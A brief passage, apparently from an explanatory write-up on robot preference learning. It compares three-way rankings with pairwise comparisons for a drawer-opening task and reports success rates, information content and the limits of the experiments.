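They also tried teaching the robot to open a drawer with a quarter as many calls. With 182 full rankings of three, it succeeded 49% of the time, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 85%. With 728 pairs, it succeeded 89% of the time. At equal utilities, the rankings would carry only 58% as much information as the pairs, so this is not a test of equal effort. One AI system supplied all the labels for a single stated goal, so none of these experiments could test whether rankings reveal disagreement between people, which is their main advantage in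 the banana example.
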